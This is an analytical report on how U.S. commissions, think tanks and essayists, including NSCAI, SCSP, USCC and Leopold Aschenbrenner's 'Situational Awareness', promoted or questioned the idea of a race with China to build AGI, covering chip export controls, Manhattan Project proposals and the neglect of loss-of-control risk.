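# Think tanks, commissions and the idea of an AGI race with China in Washington

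## The race framing and the organizations that carried it

In Washington, "AI race" usually means a contest between the United States and China to lead in artificial intelligence. The race framing is the stronger claim that the two countries are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that building it first decides the outcome. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Between 2021 and 2026, a small set of commissions, research institutes, fellowships and advocacy groups brought the race framing into national-security policy, and some of them argued against it.

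The language of an AI race reached the top of government. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI Action Plan. By September 2026 the president's version was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that line as a sign of how far the narrative has spread. The best-known statement of the full argument came from outside government, in Leopold Aschenbrenner's book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024).

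### Terms, and how chip controls are meant to work

People who agree that AGI is near may define it differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts a system as AGI only if it is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) uses a looser definition, under which AGI is technology that can complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Someone could reasonably expect AGI in three years under the looser definition and in twenty under the stricter one. Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

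Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds that there is no clear path to regaining control. It also lists a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

Compute means the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. Governments control chip exports because compute is the ingredient of AI they can most easily withhold. Algorithms can spread abroad through conversation, but a large training run needs a great many specialised processors that few firms can make. The American rules, which Washington widened in October 2022, limit sales to China of both advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) identifies the denial of extreme ultraviolet lithography,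 the technique for printing the finest circuits, as the most potent of these restrictions. If the controls work, a Chinese developer pays more for each unit of compute and trains its largest models later, so an American lead lasts longer. Supporters cite the chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who complained that his problem was chip bans, never money. IT Brief New Zealand reported the quotation from a debate at Johns Hopkins. How long the controls delay China depends on its own factories. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China in his essay, Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip was only two to three times worse on performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia product, a penalty he thought Beijing could afford.

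### Four premises

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the ideas of "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. Combined with a rival such as China, these ideas make an argument for racing to build AGI first.

1. AGI is near.
2. It will arrive suddenly, because AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up.
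3. The first to have it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival.
4. China is trying to be first.

Someone who accepts all four premises has reason to avoid anything that slows their own country's frontier development and to try to slow the competitor's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify these as the priorities of the racing view. Their list of premises replaces sudden arrival, which they treat as a supporting argument, with the assumption that national security depends on who holds the advantage. Few people in Washington dispute that assumption, but many dispute that AGI will arrive suddenly, and the policy changes depending on whether one expects it to.

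If AGI is not imminent, the sensible goal is adoption, the spread of AI use through an economy or a military, and selling chips abroad can count as winning. Parts of the Trump administration reasoned this way. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, as Transformer reports. This helps explain how an administration with "Winning the Race" on its Action Plan could also resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, a decision that angered security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). An article in AI Frontiers, *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, distinguishes preparing for a war with AI weapons, which justifies hard controls, from a contest for economic supremacy, which resembles a scramble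 for oil. Whether AGI is near remains an open question. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose estimates gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that expected dates have since moved much closer.

If AGI comes gradually, a three-month lead gives an advantage of only about three months. Rivals can watch and copy each step, and legislatures have time to act. Aschenbrenner concedes in *IV. The Project*, his chapter on a government AGI effort, that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly than he expects. The policy that fits gradual progress is testing, safety rules and ordinary competition in research.

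The third premise, that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, turns a competition into a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a "GDP race", since growth has no point at which one country has won; without a decisive advantage, the loser of an AGI contest can catch up. But the lead may not be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, the United States should spend on defenses and adoption, and an emergency national project loses its main justification. Believing the premise is also dangerous, because a country that expects its rival to gain total dominance has a motive to attack before that happens.

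If the fourth premise is false, the United States has no competitor to outrun, and by rushing it risks creating one. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They therefore recommend unilateral and cooperative safety work, and taking care not to provoke a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do so. Each country scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Only the order of the numbers matters, and racing beats restraint whatever the other side does. Taken literally, this makes the fourth premise unnecessary, since racing is the better choice even if China is not racing. The premise becomes important once racing alone carries a risk of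 its own, such as loss of control. If a hurried project could end in a system that nobody can stop, a country that races alone may do worse than if both had held back, and the choice then depends heavily on what China is actually doing.

### Five kinds of organization

The groups that took up these premises differ in who gives them their task, who pays and how they reach officials.

| Kind | Mandate | Money | Access |
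| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congressional commission | A statute sets the subject and the reports due; leaders in Congress appoint most or all members | Congress | Congress is the formal audience, though recommendations bind nobody |
| Federally funded research and development center | A federal agency sponsors the center under a long-term contract and agrees its program of work | Mainly the sponsoring agency | Government data and staff that outsiders rarely see |
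| Think tank | Its own leadership chooses the subjects | Foundations, companies, governments, individual donors | Reports, testimony, private briefings, former staff in office |
| Placement fellowship | Selects and trains people, then places them in policy jobs | Often foundations | Fellows work inside an office and answer to it |
| Advocacy group | Seeks a stated outcome, such as the passage or defeat of a bill | Donors, including companies | Lobbying, advertising, public campaigns |

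RAND operates federally funded centers for the Pentagon and also accepts philanthropic money, so readers cannot tell from the RAND name alone who paid for a paper. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer, which reports these grants, discloses that the foundation is also its primary funder. Companies pay for advocacy too. Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 telling viewers that the United States was in an AI race with China.

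The evidence of influence also differs by type of organization. A commission's recommendation may appear in a bill, where the wording can be compared. Fellowship records show who was placed and when, but not what they argued for. For a think tank, the clearest evidence is often a former employee who takes a government post and works on the same problem, though that official might have done the same thing anyway.

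### Four questions for every case

The same questions apply to a commission's report and to a campaign group's open letter.

1. Does the organization say that China is racing to AGI, and on what evidence?
2. Does it treat arriving first as decisive?
3. Does it recommend speed, denial, deterrence or communication?
4. What does it say about loss of control?

Budgets, plans and orders from the leadership are better evidence of what China is trying to do than chip factories and power plants, which show what it could do. This distinction has mattered since the race framing began. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organization needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts.

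The second question is whether an organization thinks second place means subjugation or only wants America ahead, as nearly all of them do. The third question has four answers. Speed means building faster, and denial means keeping chips and secrets from the rival. Deterrence means threatening consequences that make a bid for dominance unattractive. Communication covers talks, crisis channels and agreements on verification. Denial is the hardest to classify because the same chip rule can support a sprint to superintelligence or allow more time for safety work.

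Answers to the fourth question fall roughly into three groups. Some organizations leave out loss of control. Others use it as a reason to get well ahead, so that the leader can slow down without losing the lead. A third group sees it as a danger to winner and loser alike, and so as a reason not to race. An organization amplifies the race framing when its answers strengthen the four premises or the case for acting on them, and tempers it when its answers weaken either. Many organizations do some of both, as does the essay that stated the argument most fully.

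### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner published a 165-page series of essays in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He had worked on the company's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking internal information. He said the real reason was a memo in which he called the company's security inadequate.

Aschenbrenner's forecast extrapolates from past progress, which he counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a tripling, and that better algorithms contribute as much again. Together these give a tenfold gain each year, or ten thousandfold over four years. He then adds gains from what he calls "unhobbling", the improvements that turn a chatbot into an agent. By his comparison, four years of such growth took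 OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, so he finds it "strikingly plausible" that another jump of that size will bring AGI by 2027. He argues that hundreds of millions of copies could then do AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Kannegieter, writing for Lawfare two months after publication, objected that the timeline rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny.

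*The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War to argue that a technological lead can be decisive. A coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 of its own soldiers. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, that even a few months might be enough, and that the leader could probably disable a rival's nuclear forces by finding its submarines and missile launchers. The Gulf War shows what an existing gap in weapons can do, but it isn't evidence that software could open such a gap within a few years. Aschenbrenner relies on the intelligence explosion to support that claim.

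His treatment of China is more conditional than the essay's reputation suggests. He writes about what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI, and says he does not know its intentions. His evidence is about capacity: China can make 7-nanometer chips, has built about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and could steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. He then asks readers to proceed as if China will make an all-out effort, which makes the fourth premise, in its best-known statement, a planning assumption.

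Aschenbrenner recommends that the United States move quickly and deny China the technology. He wants laboratories to lock down their secrets and the largest computing clusters to be built on American soil. He also predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will run some form of AGI project, perhaps through contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In *IV. The Project*, he calls this prediction mainly descriptive, but critics doubted that such a description could be neutral. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that presenting AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

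Loss of control is a large part of the argument, unlike in plainer calls to beat China. Aschenbrenner regards reliable control of superhuman systems as an unsolved problem and wants a lead of about two years, so that the United States could, for example, pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. With a lead of two months, he writes, there would be no margin. He calls an early safety treaty "fanciful" and would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear. A rival who believed the rest of the essay would have strong reason to act before that point, and Aschenbrenner himself warns that the incentives for first strikes will be tremendous.

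*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, reports that the essay spread quickly, with Ivanka Trump praising it on social media and policymakers and national security officials passing it around. The article also describes private discussions between Aschenbrenner and policymakers, but it names no official who changed a decision because of him. Aschenbrenner also had a financial stake in his forecast through a hedge fund that he launched alongside the essay and that managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with him at OpenAI, told Goldman that people who want acceleration at any cost would use the essay whether or not its author agreed with them. That is plausible, but the essay cannot have influenced at least one major policy, the October 2022 chip controls, which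 were twenty months old when it appeared and which Aschenbrenner praised in it as "incredibly prescient".

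## The National Security Commission on AI and its successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a federal commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Nineteen months before the October 2022 chip controls, it recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. After it closed, Schmidt funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). The commission had barely mentioned AGI, but in January 2025 SCSP advised the incoming president to start several Manhattan Project-style programs to acquire it.

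### The commission's 2021 report

A 2018 defense act created the commission. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. The fifteen commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google, whose employers all sell cloud computing. Jason Matheny, who later became president of RAND, was also a commissioner. According to NSCAI's *The Final Report*, the mandate was to recommend how to "advance the development" of AI for national security, so the commissioners began by assuming that the government should do more with the technology.

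NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* warned that China had the might, talent and ambition to overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade. As evidence of that ambition, it cited Beijing's 2017 national AI plan, which set a goal of leading the world by 2030. The plan is good evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted, but it concerns AI in general, and the commissioners did not claim that Beijing was trying to build AGI first.

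The commission asked for a lot of money by the standards of the time. It wanted Congress to double non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That schedule implies about $2 billion in 2022 and puts more than half of the five-year total in the last year. The commission wanted another $8 billion a year for AI research at the Pentagon. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and vice chair Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, called the combined $40 billion a modest down payment and foresaw hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years. They compared the effort to the interstate highways, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or about $96 billion in 2021 dollars.

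Part of the research money would pay for a national infrastructure of cloud computing, test beds and shared data, so that researchers outside the big companies could work on advanced AI. The cloud companies with executives on the commission stood to gain from such a program, but universities did need it, since they could not afford computing on the scale the leading laboratories used.

The commission wanted the United States to speed up its own chipmaking and restrict China's. It recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced microelectronics, a lead of about four years at the industry's usual pace. Schmidt and Work estimated that reviving American chip fabrication would cost perhaps $35 billion. They noted that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. The commission also recommended export controls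 on manufacturing equipment to protect the American lead. These controls depended on allies, because Dutch and Japanese firms make some of the tools that China would otherwise buy.

NSCAI's advice to the Pentagon was mostly about adopting AI. By 2025, the armed forces were to have the shared digital infrastructure, trained people and faster purchasing needed to use AI widely. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) described putting AI to use as "a slog even after the science is settled" and expected much of the benefit to come from existing algorithms, some of them more than a decade old. It also borrowed a motto from the basketball coach John Wooden, "be quick, but don't hurry." A government that followed this advice would spend heavily on engineers and data and would have no particular reason to fear being three months behind a rival.

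The commissioners wrote that advances in AI build on one another and "confer significant first-mover advantages", and they used the word "race" freely. But they also wrote that the race for AI supremacy was unlike the space race to the moon. The competition they described had no endpoint comparable to a moon landing.

They also recommended that Washington state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, seek the same commitment from Russia and China, and set up venues to discuss with rivals how AI affects stability in a crisis. They feared escalation, especially through autonomous weapons. They wanted better testing too, because commanders will not use systems that behave unpredictably. The executive summary does not mention loss of control.

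### A paragraph on AGI

The 2021 report briefly discussed AGI. The January draft has a paragraph headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", in which NSCAI described AGI as some researchers' term for the goal of extending AI beyond narrow areas of expertise. Some experts expected particular breakthroughs to produce human-like abilities, while others thought systems would become more general one skill at a time. NSCAI took neither side. It judged breakthroughs to be "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but thought the United States should still study and pursue such systems because the economic and security effects would be enormous.

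NSCAI's published report kept the heading and the paragraph's opening sentence in a background chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*. *Artificial Intelligence in Context* also warns about forecasts, observing that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems whose writing was almost indistinguishable from human prose.

The bipartisan commission's executive summary, which a busy official would read first, does not mention AGI. So it could argue for outspending China on AI and denying it chipmaking tools without relying on any of the race framing's assumptions about AGI. The commission based its argument on military modernization, economic growth and a dangerous dependence on Taiwan.

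### From commission to private project

The commission's work ended with its report. AI Today (2025), a custom-published magazine, recounts that the team had worked so well together that its members decided to continue, and that Henry Kissinger suggested how. In the 1950s Kissinger, who later became secretary of state, had led the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller initiated at the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. It brought together people from business, the military and universities to write reports on American foreign policy and security. Its best-known report, in 1958, urged large increases in military spending to keep up with the Soviet Union.

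Schmidt launched SCSP in October 2021 and funded it through the philanthropy he runs with his wife, Wendy. Its name adds "Competitive" to that of the Rockefeller project. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became its president and chief executive, and other commission staff moved with him. They brought contacts that few new think tanks have. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked government departments for lending the commission civilian and military personnel, and described many classified and unclassified briefings.

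Congress set the commission's subject and deadline, and as a federal advisory committee the commission had to hold public meetings and release records. SCSP chooses its own subjects and has no such duties. It describes itself as a non-partisan non-profit that makes recommendations to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness. Its founder is also a technology investor, with a financial interest in how much the government spends on AI. The founder would have had the same interest if SCSP had concluded that AGI was a distraction, so the funding alone does not explain why SCSP took up AGI.

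### The turn to AGI

SCSP had adopted the race framing by May 2024, when it published *Vision for Competitiveness*, a month before Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". *Vision for Competitiveness* is modeled on NSC-68, the 1950 government paper that called for a military build-up against the Soviet Union, and describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as an "Axis of Disruptors". It offers three courses of action, the first two included mainly to make the third look necessary: carry on as before, withdraw from the world, or mobilize the technological, economic and military strength of the free world.

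*Vision for Competitiveness* asserts that other nations "will undoubtedly strive to be the first to achieve" AGI. This is less certain than "undoubtedly" suggests, because Chinese leaders might want strong AI without organizing a race to AGI. The paper describes 2025 to 2030 as the window in which the United States could secure its lead, and calls for a collective national effort to win the AGI race.

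They recommended investing in safety against both misuse and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. They also noted that a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, cannot take them back if a danger appears later. But they thought geopolitical competition made it "imperative that the AGI narrative does not predominantly focus on the risks". This argument concerns what Americans should talk about and is not evidence that the risks are small.

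SCSP set out its reasons for thinking AGI was close in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues, 2024), which it first published that September and updated in November. The paper described three trends. Large language models would keep improving as companies made them bigger. Developers would combine these models with new functions such as planning, memory, sensing and the ability to act through software. And better chips, data centers, networks and energy supplies would raise the performance of everything built on them. Maykish and colleagues expected a leap within 12 to 18 months.

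The argument is stronger than a simple extrapolation because one trend can stall while the others continue. Maykish and colleagues allowed that energy costs, data shortages or poor returns might stop the growth of language models, but expected the models to remain useful even then as an interface to other systems. Their timing is weaker, because the dates came from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both run companies that raise money on the promise of rapid progress. Altman had suggested 2025, and Amodei 2026 or 2027, though he warned against fixing on a particular day. The paper also draws on Aschenbrenner's account of how to make models plan and remember, but not on his forecast of an intelligence explosion.

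On September 30, 2024, five weeks before the presidential election, Bajraktari took the subject to a wider audience with an essay in Foreign Policy, "The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency Is Coming". The title presented AGI as an issue for the next president, whoever won. SCSP used the phrase again four months later when it wrote to Donald Trump, who had won the election.

### The January 2025 memo

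SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* is a six-page paper in the series "Memos to the President". Its stated objective is to "ensure U.S. domination of the AGI Presidency through cost-effective moves now". SCSP told the president that the two largest economies were openly competing for leadership in AGI, and that the next level of AGI was expected that year.

"Level" here refers to a scale that SCSP took from Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI. The next step, "competent", means performing at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Virtuoso", two steps further up, means matching the top one percent of skilled adults, and SCSP acknowledged that no such systems existed yet. A president reading quickly could easily take the sentence to mean that full AGI would arrive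 in 2025.

A footnote cites two sources for the forecast, Bajraktari's own essay in Foreign Policy and a blog post in which Altman made the narrower prediction that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025.

#### Comparing the two countries

SCSP compared the United States and China at three levels.

| Level | American position | Chinese position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current technology | A handful of companies made most of the world's foundation models in the previous five years; almost nine times China's private AI investment in 2023; 897 new AI companies that year | DeepSeek's V3 model, which reportedly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o |
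| National ambition | No national program with AGI in its name; a $2 billion Pentagon research campaign from 2018 | Two institutes that openly aim at AGI; a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 |
| Infrastructure | Half of the world's largest data centers; nearly half of global chip sales; over 60% of the cloud market | About 8,950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, against 4,439 in the United States; over 3 million 5G base stations; more than $100 billion pledged to chipmaking since the mid-2010s |

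The first and third levels measure what each country can do. On SCSP's own figures, the United States led in most of what is needed to train a frontier model: companies, investment, chips and data centers. China's great advantage was electricity. Total generation overstates that advantage, because China has about four times as many people and most of its power is already in use. How quickly a country can connect a new data center matters more. The 5G stations help deliver AI services to phones and factories but contribute little to building AGI.

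Only the second level concerns what China was trying to do, and the evidence there is thin. SCSP cites the 2030 goal from the 2017 plan and two research institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which it describes using their own websites. Whether two institutes amount to a national drive for AGI is disputed. American companies with the same declared aim had far more money, but SCSP leaves them out at this level because it counts only government programs. In this comparison, China looks more determined partly because its AGI research is officially state-backed.

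#### Moonshots

To close the gap in ambition, SCSP proposed parallel "moonshot" programs to acquire AGI platforms and applications for national security. It argued that AGI, unlike the space race, does not depend purely on hardware, so the government could afford several attempts at once and improve the chance that one would succeed. Trying several approaches is a reasonable hedge when nobody knows which will work.

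The claim of affordability is harder to accept. Two months earlier, Maykish and colleagues had estimated that the next generation of foundation models would cost upwards of $10 billion each. Three or four such programs would cost as much as the entire annual research budget the 2021 commission had proposed. If the government only bought access to commercial models and adapted them, it would spend much less, but then the comparison with the Manhattan Project would be misleading. The memo has no total budget, and "acquire" could mean either funding the development of new models or buying access to commercial ones.

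The most concrete proposal is a "Washington D.C. AGI System", a world-class computing cluster on a military base in the region. Building on a base would avoid slow civilian permitting, allow the use of military engineers, and give agencies ready access to AGI applications. The president's AI czar would oversee the project, and a general officer would lead it, as in Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program for Covid-19 vaccines.

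SCSP also wanted the White House to set up a six-month steering committee immediately. The precedent was the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose members included scientists who helped to develop radar and the atomic bomb. The new committee would report directly to the president and have its own resources to turn pilot projects into "multiple Manhattan-styled programs" with ambitious deadlines. For the longer term, a small team of technology strategists would work under the vice president. In 2021, the commission had similarly requested a Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president.

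These historical models were organized quite differently. The 1940 committee gave research contracts to universities and companies. The Manhattan Project built secret government sites, and Warp Speed paid private firms to develop vaccines and bought doses in advance. A president's choice among them would determine who owned the resulting AGI and who could decide to switch it off. SCSP left the matter open, listing "the nationalization issue" among the things the government should clarify.

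New funding vehicles would immediately pay for the moonshots and for AI in the civilian departments. A national infrastructure bank would then offer cheap loans, loan guarantees and equity for large projects such as data centers. The bank could draw in private capital, so each public dollar would support more construction, but taxpayers would bear part of the loss if demand for computing fell short.

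#### Attack and defense

SCSP believed that Washington had organized too late for cyber warfare, although the Reagan administration had been thinking about cyber attack and defense as early as 1984. To avoid repeating the mistake, SCSP recommended that the National Security Council prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that adversaries had weaponized against the United States. Its examples were platforms for biological weapons, autonomous systems for cyber attack, and autonomous propaganda aimed at American citizens.

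Because the proposal applies only to a "weaponized" system, it is a plan for responding to a threat, and is narrower than a policy of sabotaging any rival that comes close to AGI. But the distinction would be hard to apply in practice, because the model that writes malicious code can also write ordinary code, and an intelligence agency might see only a data center and its electricity use. SCSP does not say what proof a president would need, how the attack would be carried out, or what would happen if the rival had copies of the system elsewhere. It also does not consider that China could draw up the same options against a cluster on a military base near Washington, which would be an unusually attractive target.

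The defensive proposals are more conventional. They include security standards for laboratories, protection for model weights, and strict export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data. SCSP would also extend the government's counter-proliferation work on chemical, biological and radiological weapons to AGI. Of the four possible answers to the race with China, SCSP therefore gives the most space to speed and denial, and its attack options are an early form of deterrence.

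The SCSP memo devotes little space to communication. One item calls for international cooperation on AGI security through shared information, joint research, and norms and standards "to mitigate global risks". The items on counter-proliferation and intellectual property also mention international cooperation. The memo names no partners and proposes no talks with Beijing, although in 2021 the commission had recommended discussing crisis stability with Beijing.

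The memo does not mention loss of control, such as an American system that its own operators could not correct. Every specific danger it describes comes from an adversary who steals AGI, spreads it or turns it into a weapon. It also omits the recommendation to invest against misalignment that SCSP had made eight months earlier. Its only reference to "safe and controllable" AGI is in the description of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

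A six-page memo to a president has to be selective, but omitting loss of control matters because that risk could make racing a bad choice even for the winner. Aschenbrenner, who also wanted speed, used the danger to argue for a lead long enough to allow a pause. SCSP instead promised "dominance for the next century" and warned that the alternative was to cede leadership to China "over time". If leadership slips away gradually, though, the case for emergency programs is weaker.

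### After the memo

SCSP's AGI work since then has been mostly educational. At the end of 2025, SCSP's *The Algorithmic Edge* promoted short courses made with the online education company Coursera, including a set of "AI + AGI" credentials for people in national security. The courses were part of an effort to make public employees fluent in AI, which is closer to the commission's old concern with AI adoption than to a moonshot.

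In June 2026 the reports SCSP displayed included studies of electric vehicles, espionage with AI and the lessons of modern war, alongside a tracker of what it calls the "decisive decade" of competition with China. This suggests that AGI had become one subject among many, but it is weak evidence of what SCSP believes, and there is no clear sign that it has abandoned its January 2025 proposals. Its founder, Schmidt, broke with them more visibly in March 2025, two months after the memo, when he put his name to a paper that argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI.

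## The congressional commission that asked for a Manhattan Project for AGI

Two months before SCSP wrote its memo, a congressional commission, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), asked for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The request was the first of 32 recommendations in a report of almost 800 pages, published on November 19, 2024. Most of the report is about trade, Taiwan and the Chinese military, and the request takes up one paragraph and two bullet points.

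### A standing commission on China

Congress created USCC in October 2000, the same month President Clinton signed the law that made normal trade relations with China permanent. The commission reports to Congress every year on how economic ties with China affect American security. The Democratic and Republican leaders in the House and the Senate each choose three of its twelve commissioners. USCC has no closing date, unlike NSCAI, which closed after it had reported.

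The commissioners work from public hearings, staff research and government briefings, some of them classified. According to USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), they heard 59 witnesses at six hearings in 2024, and all twelve voted to approve the report. They agreed on ten top recommendations and listed the one on AGI first.

The unanimous vote covered the whole report, so it doesn't show that all twelve commissioners cared much about AGI. The second item on the list of ten would end duty-free entry for parcels worth less than $800, and one of them could have voted for the report mainly to get that.

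In 2024, the commission's policy analysts worked on economics and trade or on security and foreign affairs. Nobody on the staff list had a job title in technology, though the commission consulted outside experts.

### Contracts and a priority rating

The USCC chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) opens with a recommendation that Congress establish and fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and it names two specific steps.

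The first step is to give the executive branch broad authority, and money, to sign multiyear contracts with "leading" AI, cloud and data-center companies "and others". Congress normally provides money one year at a time, and an agency needs special permission to promise a supplier payments over several years. A company can borrow against such a promise to build a data center that will take years to pay for itself. The recommendation includes no sum, deadline or lead agency. The word "leading" favors companies that are already large, whereas NSCAI wanted part of its research budget to give outsiders access to computing.

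The second step is a DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. A company must generally accept a rated order and fill it before unrated ones, and DX orders go ahead of those with the lower rating, DO. Suppose a factory that makes electrical transformers has a DX order from the AGI project, a DO order from an Air Force base and an unrated order from a city utility. If it can't deliver all three on time, the AGI project gets its transformers first and the utility gets them last.

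The Pentagon keeps the DX rating for a small number of urgent programs. In 2007, for example, it gave the rating to the mine-resistant trucks it was rushing to Iraq. AI would be a much bigger category, because its "ecosystem" could include chips, cooling equipment, generators and the parts for all of them. DX orders have equal priority among themselves, so the rating helps less as more orders carry it. It also only changes whose orders existing factories fill first, and doesn't create new factories.

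American priority rules also don't apply abroad. USCC noted in the same chapter that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes almost all of the most advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design. Washington could tell Nvidia which customer to supply first, but it could not use a DX rating to order a plant in Taiwan to make more chips.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted six recommendations on emerging technology among the 32. Only in the AGI item did the commissioners call for a race. Others of the six would restrict imports of Chinese humanoid robots, keep Chinese investors off the boards of American start-ups and supervise Chinese involvement in biotechnology. Elsewhere in the top ten, the commissioners asked for more staff and better data at the office that enforces export controls, so they wanted to restrict China's access to technology as well as speed up American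 work. They did not propose talks with Beijing about AI in any of the ten, although the technology chapter describes several earlier talks, including a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024.

### Where the idea came from

Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former national-security aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, told Axios in February 2025 that he had proposed the idea. He and Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice chair, were still presenting the report to Congress and the new administration.

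Kuiken said that AGI seemed to be where everyone was headed and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. He expected the work to run through contracts with AI companies and said the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He argued that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had also run through contracts with industry. DuPont and other companies did build and run much of the Manhattan Project, but the government owned the plants and the bomb, and an Army general was in charge. USCC did not say whether the government would own the AGI it paid for or only buy the right to use it.

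Axios asked both men about the dangers. Asked about the possibility that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the United States government had the capability, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He added that there were definitely risks along the way, which "we're gonna have to confront". His preference, which most Americans would share, was about who should own AGI, but the question was whether anybody could control it. Democratic ownership would not make a system safer if its owners could not stop it.

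Schriver gave a similar answer on regulation. He thought the administration wanted to unleash the companies but was not "completely allergic" to rules as things developed. He wasn't worried at that point, and said he would worry more if the United States were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

The recommendation has no safety conditions either. The commissioners did not ask for testing before the government accepts a system, limits on what the system may do, or research on control. Elsewhere in the report, though, they recommended that Congress's auditors examine the safety certificates of consumer products and medical devices imported from China.

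#### Planning for a surprise

Kuiken's case did not depend on knowing what China was doing. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than anyone had thought.

There is some sense in this argument, because American intelligence has missed foreign weapons programs before, and an AI laboratory is easier to hide than a missile range. DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out two months after the report, surprised many people in Washington. But no evidence could count against the argument. If the agencies find a Chinese AGI program, it implies that the United States should race, and if they find nothing, it implies that the United States should race in case they missed something. A fear of surprise could also justify much cheaper steps, such as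 hiring more people to watch Chinese laboratories. Aschenbrenner had made much the same planning assumption five months before the report.

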